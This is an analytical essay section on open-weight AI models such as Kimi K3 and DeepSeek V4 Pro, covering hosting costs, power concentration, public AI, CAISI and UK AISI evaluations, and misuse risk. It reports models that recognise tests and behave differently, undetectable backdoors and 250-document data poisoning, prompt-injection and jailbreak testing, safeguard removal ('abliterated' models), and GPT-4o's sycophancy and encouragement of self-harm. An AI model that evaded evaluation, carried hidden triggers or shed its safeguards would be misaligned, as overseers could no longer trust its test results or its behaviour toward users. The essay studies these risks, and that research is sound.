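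### Why hosting is cheaper

The Hugging Face user's measurements help explain why most organisations would reach K3 through a hosting company. The 16 accelerators produced 17 tokens per second when handling one request at a time. With 54 requests at once, they produced 147 per second in total, because they can use each weight they read for several requests. At September's rental price, a million tokens would cost about $1,200 with one request at a time and $138 with 54.

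Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven hosts offering the model on release day through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services. Most charged the same prices. The comparison is unfair to the Hugging Face user, who had older accelerators and hadn't reached the system's limit, but it does show the advantage of scale. NVIDIA's *Kimi K3*, a guide to installing the model, includes one setup with 32 H200s, and Hyperstack reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators. A host can keep that many in use with requests from thousands of customers, while a ministry's would be mostly idle at night.

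Self-hosting therefore makes most sense for small models, for organisations with constant heavy use, and for those that can't let their data leave their premises. A ministry that spent $600,000 on a server could have bought 40 billion tokens of output from a host instead. The same costs also prevent many people who would misuse K3 from running it on their own machines.

Download counts don't show how many people run models themselves. Tan and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had 6 million downloads a month on Hugging Face in May 2025. One person's automated tests can download a model hundreds of times, while a hosting company can serve a million customers from a single download. Hardware sales are slightly better evidence of private use. Engadget mentions that demand for Mac Studios to run AI reportedly took Apple by surprise. There are clearly enough enthusiasts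 to matter to computer makers, but most people who use open models may still do so through somebody else's servers.

### Whether a host's customer is still a consumer

A person who pays a host for a model's answers can't inspect the weights the host runs, and may not be able to change them. The host can also raise its prices, record questions or close the account. By the definition in the previous section, this person is a consumer. Someone who rents accelerators and installs the model on them is a user, even though someone else owns the machines, because they choose the weights and can fine-tune them or take them elsewhere.

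The host's terms can restrict the customer further. Databricks, a data company that offers Kimi models, forbids customers to use the models or their outputs to build or improve anything that competes with them. Its terms describe the models as "proprietary." A customer could instead download K3 from Hugging Face and be bound only by Moonshot's licence, but would then have to find accelerators to run it.

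The licence also affects which companies can host a model. The K3 and K3.1 Pro licences require larger hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the $20 million threshold "comically low," because almost every cloud company that resells models already exceeds it. A host probably has to share its revenue with Moonshot, although a bank can use K3 internally for free. The agreement also creates a business relationship that the US government could prohibit, whereas previously an American host only had to download a file. A customer's access to this open model may therefore depend on whether the host and Moonshot reach an agreement and whether the government allows it.

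Even so, the customer can move to another host, which Fable 5's customers couldn't do. Moonshot's own service accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so changing supplier may take little work. People who never download the weights still benefit from the right to do so, as long as a few capable hosts download them.

### Concentration of power

Widder, Whittaker and West argued in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024) that claims about "open" AI often distract from how few companies dominate its development and deployment. They also argued that people wrongly apply ideas from free software to AI. A programmer can run and change most free programs on an ordinary computer, but a large AI model also needs scarce hardware, data and labour. If a few companies control these resources, publishing the model's weights doesn't give the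 resources to anyone else.

Outside developers may even strengthen those companies. They build tools, tests and improvements for open models, and Tan and colleagues point out that the makers of closed models can use this work for free. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, similarly calls openness a tool and "not a cure." Its view isn't independent support here, since Whittaker helped found the institute and West helps run it.

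The hardware market gives the objection some support. According to Engadget, three companies make about 90% of the world's main type of computer memory. Nvidia has reportedly told cloud companies around the world that at least 51% of their services must go to customers from outside China. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, but if the report is accurate, one supplier can influence who rents accelerators in countries where it owns no data centres, however permissive a model's licence is.

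Defenders of open weights reply that anyone can host an open model, so companies can undercut each other and customers can leave a bad supplier without changing models. With a closed model, only the developer and its chosen partners can sell access, so they can set the price.

K3 only partly supports this reply. Customers could choose between suppliers, which reduces lock-in. But most of the seven hosts charged exactly what Moonshot did, perhaps because the licence made them pay for the right to host. These were also first-day prices, set when competition had hardly begun. A model under the MIT licence, such as DeepSeek's R1, should support the defenders better, because hosts don't have to pay its developer.

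The two sides are partly talking about different markets. Open weights can create competition in selling the outputs of an existing model. They do much less to change who makes the accelerators or who can afford to train the next model, and Widder and colleagues are most persuasive on this point. An essay from Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that only decentralising and democratising access to AI can reduce the concentration of power. Even if that is right, access to weights is only one of the things that would have to be spread more widely.

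In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Databricks co-founder Konwinski (2026) worries that a handful of private companies now decide who can work on the most advanced AI. But he takes the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously and doesn't want "openness at all costs." He proposes shared research institutions with enough resources to compete with the companies.

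### Public AI

Tan and colleagues want governments and other public bodies to provide what people need besides the weights, an approach they call "public AI." Public money would pay for running and adapting models as well as training them. Institutions that answer to the public, such as universities, national laboratories and non-profits, would host and maintain the models. Private companies would have to commit to openness and safety, or at least face pressure to.

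Published weights have been compared to free books in a library whose catalogue has grown so large that readers must hire a private guide, a role played by the hosts that provide access to models. The weights are still a public good, but only people who can pay a host benefit from them. Some public hosts already exist. For example, the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States lets researchers run and examine open models on shared machines, so they don't need their own.

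Tan and colleagues answer the objection that commercial hosting already works by arguing that hosts may disappear and developers may withdraw permission. They cite Meta's Llama licence, which Meta can revoke. This is a good reason to avoid Llama, but a weaker argument against commercial hosting in general, since a permissive licence and several competing hosts remove much of the risk. Their case is stronger for people the market serves badly. Sweden's GPT-SW3, for example, began as a response to ChatGPT's poor performance in Swedish and other Nordic languages.

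Tan and colleagues accept that public projects can be wasteful and that private interests can capture them. They point to the physics laboratory CERN and the web standards body W3C as institutions that have worked, and suggest that public money could go to existing non-profits. But a government that pays for the machines can decide who may use them, so people would need legal protection against losing access, much as they do with a private supplier. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that cheaper public hosting would also help companies such as Meta, because more people could then afford to build products on those companies' models.

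### Switzerland's Apertus

Public institutions can build their own models, as Switzerland's Apertus shows. Two technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it on 2 September 2025. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and its training data covered more than 1,800 languages. The developers prioritized transparency and set out to follow European copyright law.

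Apertus has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it without a revenue limit like K3's. At 4 bits, the smaller version fits on the household's graphics card and the larger one on the library's 64 GB machine. A Swiss town could therefore use its own computer to run a model built by public institutions, and no company could withdraw it.

Most early reactions to the project were positive, but they don't show how many people use it. The figures for similar projects are discouraging. In May 2025, the fully open OLMo 2 7B had 29,000 monthly downloads, while Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size, had 6 million. Tan and colleagues add that even the popular open models had far fewer consumer users than OpenAI and Anthropic.

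Apertus is limited mainly by its ability, and the first version was far behind the leading models. Some critics judged it as a chatbot, which was only a secondary purpose. The developers meant it mainly as a base for researchers and businesses to adapt, so many people who want to use it need the engineering skills that public AI was supposed to make less necessary. Updates followed in June and July 2026, after a nine-month gap. By then Moonshot had released K3, which has 40 times as many weights as the larger Apertus model. A town council could still use a public model less capable than K3 to translate its letters or search its records, but it would need a company's model for the hardest work.

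## What outsiders can learn from published weights

A town that can't afford to run Kimi K3 can still benefit from its published weights if a university or government institute examines the model and reports what it finds. Developers themselves often report little. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases by nine large Chinese AI companies and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). Only nine of the releases had results available by launch day. SemiAnalysis cautioned that the companies may have run tests without publishing them. When the weights are public, outsiders can run their own tests without waiting for the company to publish.

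### What a researcher can do with a copy

Someone who holds a model's weights can repeat a test on exactly the same model. The developer of a closed model can change it at any time. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI then went back to an earlier version. This protected customers but left outsiders unable to study the faulty version. With an open model, two laboratories can confirm that they have the same copy by comparing a hash, a short code that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash.

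A researcher can also read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates on the way to an answer. In the two-weight model described earlier, a customer who asks about making a poison sees only a refusal, while someone with the weights can see that the −6 from the poison input caused it. Real models calculate thousands of such numbers for every token, so researchers look for patterns that recur when a model does something specific, such as writing in French. Because a pattern can accompany a behaviour without causing it, they then change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes too.

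Fine-tuning helps researchers tell whether a model lacks an ability or has been trained not to use it. Suppose a model answers none of the 100 questions in a chemistry test. The developer may have kept the knowledge out of the training data, or may only have trained the model to refuse. A researcher can fine-tune the model on a few examples and repeat the test. If the score jumps to 60, the model probably already had the knowledge. If reaching that score takes thousands of examples, the fine-tuning may have taught the model the answers, and the researcher learns less about the model the developer released. Casper and colleagues consider tests on modified models necessary because people who download an open model can modify it too.

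Some outsiders have more access to closed models than ordinary customers do. Government testers, for example, have used versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models without the outer filters. But the company decides who gets this access, whereas anyone can download an open model, including critics the developer would not have invited.

Models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it. Fangcun, a Chinese safety group, tested a DeepSeek model through the company's public API in October 2026 and warned that the model often seemed to know it was under evaluation, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Hua, Qin and colleagues had studied a possible remedy in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), in work that depended on both fine-tuning and access to activations. They trained an open model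 with 49 billion weights to write code in one style during tests and in another during normal use. They then altered its activations, using a pattern they had extracted before that training, and the model wrote code in its normal-use style even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test.

The researchers had created the habit themselves, so it is uncertain how well the method works on habits that models acquire in ordinary training. Someone with only API access can't try the method.

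### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Kimi models

The most detailed public evaluations of Chinese open models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI (2026) reported in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own figures had made it look about as good as models only two months old.

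CAISI ran the weights on cloud servers it controlled and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. It used nine benchmarks in five fields. Two of the benchmarks contained questions that CAISI considered safe from leaks into training data: PortBench, its own private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, and a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The table shows seven of the nine benchmarks.

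| Benchmark | Field | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 100% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 81% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 32% (estimated from a sample) | 71% |

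V4 Pro came close to GPT-5.5 in mathematics and science but fell far behind on both tests with protected questions. Training for well-known benchmarks would produce this pattern, though the protected tests may simply be harder.

CAISI combined the scores using a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the probability of success is 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))). A model therefore has a 50% chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that 200 extra points triple the odds of success. V4 Pro has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI got the eight-month figure by comparing V4 Pro's ability with those of earlier American models. GPT-5,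 from August 2025, was at a similar level.

In July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3's cyber abilities before Moonshot had published the weights. They used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open model at cyber tasks. K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

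The two institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network, a task that takes 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so this success doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-defended company.

CAISI's reports on Z.ai's models suggest that they lag less in cyber skills than V4 Pro does overall. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 had cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. UK AISI found the same on its own narrow cyber tasks. CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). NIST again estimated a lag of about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese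 AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

### Objections to CAISI's methods and comparisons

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which ordered the suspension of Fable 5, so its reports on American companies' rivals invite suspicion. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented it as a test of "American vs. adversary AI." The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the centre "likely has its own political agenda." It contrasts the widening gap CAISI reports with the fairly steady gap on Artificial Analysis's index.

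Some of CAISI's findings favour the Chinese models, which makes a simple charge of bias less convincing. It found V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks. It also tried to hijack GLM-5.2 with 31 publicly known attacks, hiding instructions in the emails, calendar events and documents the model was working with, and none succeeded. CAISI says it committed to its V4 Pro benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't have picked those where DeepSeek did badly.

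The measured gap between Chinese and US models still depends on the choice of benchmarks. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese lag at 3% in October 2026. That figure is based on LiveBench, where DeepSeek's newer V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 points and Anthropic's best score was 83.4. A difference in points can't be converted directly into months of lag, and scores bunch together on tests that most leading models do well on. V4 Pro, for example, was 3 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on OTIS-AIME-2025 and 34 behind on PortBench.

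CAISI counts its five fields equally and combines them into a single ability score for each model. A company that only wants help with mathematics would learn more from the separate scores. CAISI also keeps PortBench's questions private, so outsiders can't check them, but if it published them, developers could train models on them.

The choice of comparison models is also open to criticism. For the cost comparison, CAISI excluded American models that performed much worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark. This is useful to someone choosing between two inexpensive models, but it doesn't show how much a customer would save by switching from GPT-5.5. CAISI also used DeepSeek's own prices, although other hosts can offer an open model for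 less.

CAISI's first evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to iHLS, an Israeli security news site. Only one of the American models, gpt-oss, had open weights, so the comparison was mostly between open-weight and closed models.

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) points out that the report on Kimi K3 did not name the American models used for comparison, which averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had scored 57.2% in the GLM-5.2 report two weeks earlier, so the average must include at least one much stronger model. The two institutes also tested the American models with their outer safeguards off. That is the right way to measure the most a model can do, but customers using the public versions might not get the same results.

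When CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards, it left the American models' filters on and added none to GLM-5.2, because someone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own machine wouldn't have one. It warned that Z.ai's own service might give different results. A hospital choosing between two hosted services would need a test of those services.

Small choices in the test set-up also affect scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Its score on ExploitBench was 21.4% in one CAISI report and 24% in the next, though the published model hadn't changed. Critics with enough hardware can rerun the public benchmarks on GLM-5.2 to see how much such choices matter, but they can't do the same for unnamed American models with their safeguards off.

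### Censorship and insecure code

In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Later that year it described Kimi K2 Thinking as "highly censored in Chinese," with censorship rates similar to those of DeepSeek's R1-0528.

When a company's chatbot avoids a subject, the cause may be in the weights or in a filter on the company's server. Researchers can find out by running the weights without the filter. The American security company CrowdStrike did this in 2025 with DeepSeek's original R1 model. The model refused 45% of requests to write software for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government bans. In many of these cases, it planned the program in its visible reasoning before declining to write it. Since DeepSeek's servers played no role, the refusals came at least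 partly from the weights.

CrowdStrike also tested whether political details affect the security of R1's code. It gave the model programming tasks and, in some versions, added irrelevant facts about the customer. Without these details, 19% of the code had security flaws. When the prompt placed the customer's industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write bad code. Its researchers suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules might have given certain words negative associations, which then affected unrelated work, but they didn't establish the cause. The result applies to one model from January 2025, and the test would have to be repeated on V4 Pro to know whether it has the same problem.

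A standard coding test would have missed this effect because its tasks don't mention Tibet. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that Chinese models can behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect." CrowdStrike's experiment makes that concern reasonable, but it also shows that outsiders can detect such a difference once they know what to vary. The same test would be worth running on American models.

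### Training data, purpose and the copy on the server

Researchers can't tell from a model's weights what data it was trained on. NVIDIA lists the size of K3's training data, and how Moonshot collected and labelled it, as "undisclosed." Test results are harder to interpret without this information. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3's ability to find flaws in open-source programs. Code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. In those runs, the model may have discovered the flaws, or it may have remembered a corrected version of the program. With access to the training data, Irregular could have checked whether it included those programs and tested the model on programs it didn't include.

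Researchers also cannot infer the developer's purpose from the weights. A model may avoid the subject of Tibet because its developer followed a legal requirement, acted on a political conviction, or used training texts that already avoided the subject, and these can all produce similar weights. The House committee says that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing." Evidence for that has to come from ownership records, laws, internal documents or people who worked for the developers.

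A company that hosts a model for customers may not be running the published version. It might round the weights to fewer bits to save memory, add a filter or hidden instructions, or substitute a cheaper model. Customers can't check this with a hash because they can't inspect the file on the host's server.

The customer can compare the host's answers with those of the published model. Suppose a researcher runs the published model and finds that it answers a borderline question 5% of the time. She sends the same question to the host 100 times, and the host answers it 20 times. If the host were running the same model in the same way, the chance of 20 or more answers would be about one in ten million. She can conclude that something is different, but not whether it is the weights or the settings. One question isn't enough to detect every change, so a proper test uses many.

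Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a statistical test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) and applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. The answers from 11 of them differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Rounding can cause such differences, so they don't prove that the companies were cheating. A dishonest host could also try to recognise the test and use the correct model only during it.

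Audits have to separate the effects of these differences. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested K3 on Moonshot's own service, with a filter and the model's step-by-step reasoning on, and tested the official weights on another company's servers with both off. The host, the filter and the reasoning changed at once, so a difference between the results could come from any of them. Changing one at a time would have made the cause clearer.

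### Why a clean test can't rule out a backdoor

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input triggers it, so a model with a backdoor can pass every test that doesn't include that input.

Trying every possible trigger is hopeless. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000^10, or 10^50, sequences of ten tokens. A computer that had tested a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered only about 4 × 10^26 by now.

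Someone with the weights could instead look for signs of a backdoor inside the model, but this approach has limits. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues used standard cryptographic assumptions to prove that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that testers can't find by querying the model. The testers couldn't feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from an honestly trained one. For certain simple kinds of network, even an inspector with all the weights and training data can't feasibly tell whether there is a backdoor. Only someone with a secret key can easily produce an input that triggers it.

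The stronger result doesn't cover large language models, which have a different structure and training process. Neither result is evidence that any published model has a backdoor, and inspectors may well catch a clumsily made one. But the proofs mean that nobody can offer a general test that finds every backdoor, however skilled its maker, so a government institute can't certify that a model has none just because its own tests found nothing.

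The developer may not know about a backdoor either, because someone else may have slipped malicious documents into the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, UK AISI, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, studied this kind of attack by training models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. About 250 malicious documents were enough to create a backdoor at every size, even though the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. In the largest models, these documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

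The study suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share, which would make larger models harder to poison. The study's backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, and the largest model tested had less than 1% of K3's weights, so it isn't clear whether 250 documents would be enough for a subtler behaviour or a leading model. Still, a developer could honestly deny planting a backdoor without knowing that its model has one.

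Other people can also add a backdoor after publication. Casper and colleagues explain that different groups often modify an open model in turn, and any of these changes could introduce harmful behaviour. Comparing hashes protects against a secretly altered copy of the official release. It doesn't help with a fine-tuned version, whose weights are supposed to be different, or with a backdoor that was there from the start.

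### Claims that inspection can settle

Tests can show that a model has an ability. K3 failed the simulated network attack nine times but completed it once, so it can do it under those conditions. It is harder to show that a model lacks an ability. K3 produced no attack of the most serious kind on ExploitBench, but someone with better tools or a fine-tuned version might get further. CAISI acknowledges this limit in its GLM-5.2 report. CAISI tested only whether prompts could get past the safeguards, and it describes the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

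Tests can also measure how often a model does something in ordinary use. Suppose a bank wants to know how often a model inserts a particular security flaw into the code it writes. The bank runs the model on 30,000 randomly chosen typical requests and finds no case of the flaw. If the true rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^30,000. That probability falls to 5% when p is about one in 10,000, so the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate is lower than that.

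This calculation applies only to requests like those in the sample. If an attacker knows a trigger that never occurs in the bank's normal work, the rate for that trigger could be 100% and the bank would still have seen 30,000 clean results. Another million ordinary requests wouldn't reveal it. But the bank can limit what a backdoor could do by reviewing the code before using it and keeping the model away from its payment systems.

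## The risks that open release adds

A bank can keep a model away from its own payment systems, but neither the bank nor the developer can control what a criminal does with a copy of the same weights. Critics and defenders mostly agree on this, but they disagree about how much danger open release adds, because criminals can also misuse closed models, search engines and older software.

### What a developer gives up

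The developer of a closed model can see how customers use it. Anthropic, for example, found that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development." It banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If those people had run Kimi K3 on rented accelerators, Moonshot would probably not have known.

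Some monitoring can continue after a model's weights are published. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that a company offering an open model as a service knows which model it is running, so the developer could ask the company to watch for misuse. This should work best for the largest models, which few people can afford to run privately, but it doesn't work for a small model on a laptop.

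According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the non-profit Far.ai also found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many subjects. But xAI and Google can change their models or filters for every customer. The security company Mindgard spent a week getting past the safeguards on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 and reported the problem to Moonshot, but had received no answer when CBS News published its article. Even if Moonshot had produced a fix, anyone who wanted to misuse K2.6 could have kept using the old copy.

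Businesses that build products on an open model often receive a version that other people have changed. They may have compressed it to save memory, fine-tuned it or merged it with another model. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper that such changes can weaken a model's safeguards while leaving its performance intact, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). A business that tests only the model's performance may not notice the weaker safeguards. Anyone who modifies the model before the business receives it could also add a backdoor.

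The original release can have flaws as well. Revolut, a European online bank, moved 2,000 engineers from closed models to Chinese open ones and cut its coding costs by 90%, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. If such a model wrote insecure code in some circumstances, as CrowdStrike found with DeepSeek's R1, that code could end up in a lot of software. Each business using the model would have to learn of the problem and replace its own copy.

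### Models without safeguards

Removing an open model's safeguards is cheap, and people do it often. They call the result "uncensored" or "abliterated." CBS News reports that a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face brings up more than 8,000 models, though many of these are probably versions of the same few models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel mention hundreds based on gpt-oss alone.

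OpenAI knew before it released gpt-oss that the model's refusals wouldn't stop a determined person. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers trained a copy to comply with unsafe requests. The copy refused almost none of them and kept its performance on general benchmarks such as GPQA. OpenAI didn't publish that copy, but other people soon made their own.

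Some models have weak safeguards even before anyone modifies them. According to The Decoder, K3 helped UK AISI and CAISI develop attacks "without pushback." CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in its comparison.

The number of modified models is weak evidence of how much harm they do. A person might want one for fiction, for security research or for a recipe that the original model wouldn't provide.

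### The marginal-risk test

Guillaume Princen, who heads Anthropic's international business, says open-weight models carry "more risk by definition," according to Cybernews. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* calls the idea that they are inherently dangerous "misguided." A definition can't settle the question, because an open model that accurately describes a dangerous pathogen may add nothing if a public website does the same.

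Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask about marginal risk, the harm that open release adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Their test has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
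5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

For example, criminals sent scam emails long before language models existed, and email filters can catch them whether a person or a machine wrote them. A study showing that an open model can write a convincing scam email therefore completes only the first step. To complete the fourth, it would have to show that open models let criminals send more of these emails or get more of them past the filters.

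Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded only that none of the six showed by itself that open models had made society less safe, not that the studies were wrong.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into hospital computers, and a developer then publishes a model that is good at hacking. The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the test.

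| Situation | Attempts | Success rate | Break-ins | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 1,000 | 2.0% | 20 | – |
| Release, and only attackers use the model | 1,000 | 2.6% | 26 | 6 |
| Release, and hospitals use it too | 1,000 | 2.08% | 20.8 | 0.8 |
| The same, but the model attracts new attackers | 1,300 | 2.08% | 27.04 | 7.04 |

In the third row, the hospitals use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses, which cuts the 2.6% success rate by a fifth. The release then adds less than one break-in a year on average. In the last row, each attempt is no more likely to succeed, but more people try because the tool is free and capable. A study that measures only how much a model improves an attacker's chances would miss these extra attempts.

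Researchers rarely know any of these numbers, because nobody can observe the same year with and without a release. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that people who compare marginal risks need to agree on what would have happened otherwise, which is often difficult. The baseline they choose can determine the result. If criminals could already get most of the same help from a jailbroken closed model, the success rate without the release might be 2.5%. The release would then add one break-in before the hospitals respond, instead of the six in the table.

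Small increases in risk can also add up to a large one. Suppose five developers each publish a slightly better model, each raising the success rate by 0.2 percentage points. Every developer can truthfully claim to have added only two break-ins a year, but together they have added ten. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

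Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their test doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits and can't account for kinds of harm nobody has thought of yet.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss-120b as capable as they could in biology and hacking before OpenAI published it. They imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. After removing the model's refusals, they further trained one copy to do biology tasks with a web browser and another to solve hacking puzzles with a command line.

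They compared the biology version of gpt-oss with a copy of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse requests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High," the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of the four main benchmarks and scored lower on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In four further tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with browsing.

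The special training made less difference in hacking. The team trained the model on 264 puzzles from security competitions, then tested it on harder, professional-level ones. Its score rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. Every model scored zero on five simulated networks unless it received hints.

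The hacking version often failed because it mismanaged its time, misused its tools or gave up too soon. This suggests that a more capable general model would do better without special training in hacking. A year later, K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at UK AISI's simulated attack, which fits that expectation, although the networks were different.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified gpt-oss hadn't reached High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a small amount to the biological abilities of open models. On most of the tests, another open model already did about as well as gpt-oss.

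The study could be wrong in either direction. The team didn't give rival open models the same training, so it probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over them. But it used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more capability from the model. The benchmarks were mostly harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack, and they can't show whether a novice could do the laboratory work. OpenAI was also judging its own product, though SecureBio took part in some of the testing.

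The imagined attacker was an expert, while OpenAI's biology threshold is about help given to novices. The difference may not matter much, since one expert could modify a model and publish it for everyone else.

The results apply to a model from August 2025. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. Their study therefore can't reassure anyone about K3, which is much more capable.

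### The lag in hacking ability

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how long defenders have before open models catch up with today's closed ones. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. Some suited a data analyst with little security knowledge, and others needed an expert with more than ten years' experience. The institute also tested the models on the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

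| Open model | Test | Closed model it matched | Lag | Cost compared with a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 against $15.17 per task |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | $46 against $85 per run |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 against $12.50 per task |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated network | None (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months | $1.19 against $85 per run |

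The institute's headline lag of four to seven months is for GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two open models. Its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 found a lag of six to ten months, so the gap has narrowed. The prices also matter, because an attacker who can make many attempts at a dollar each may not need the best model.

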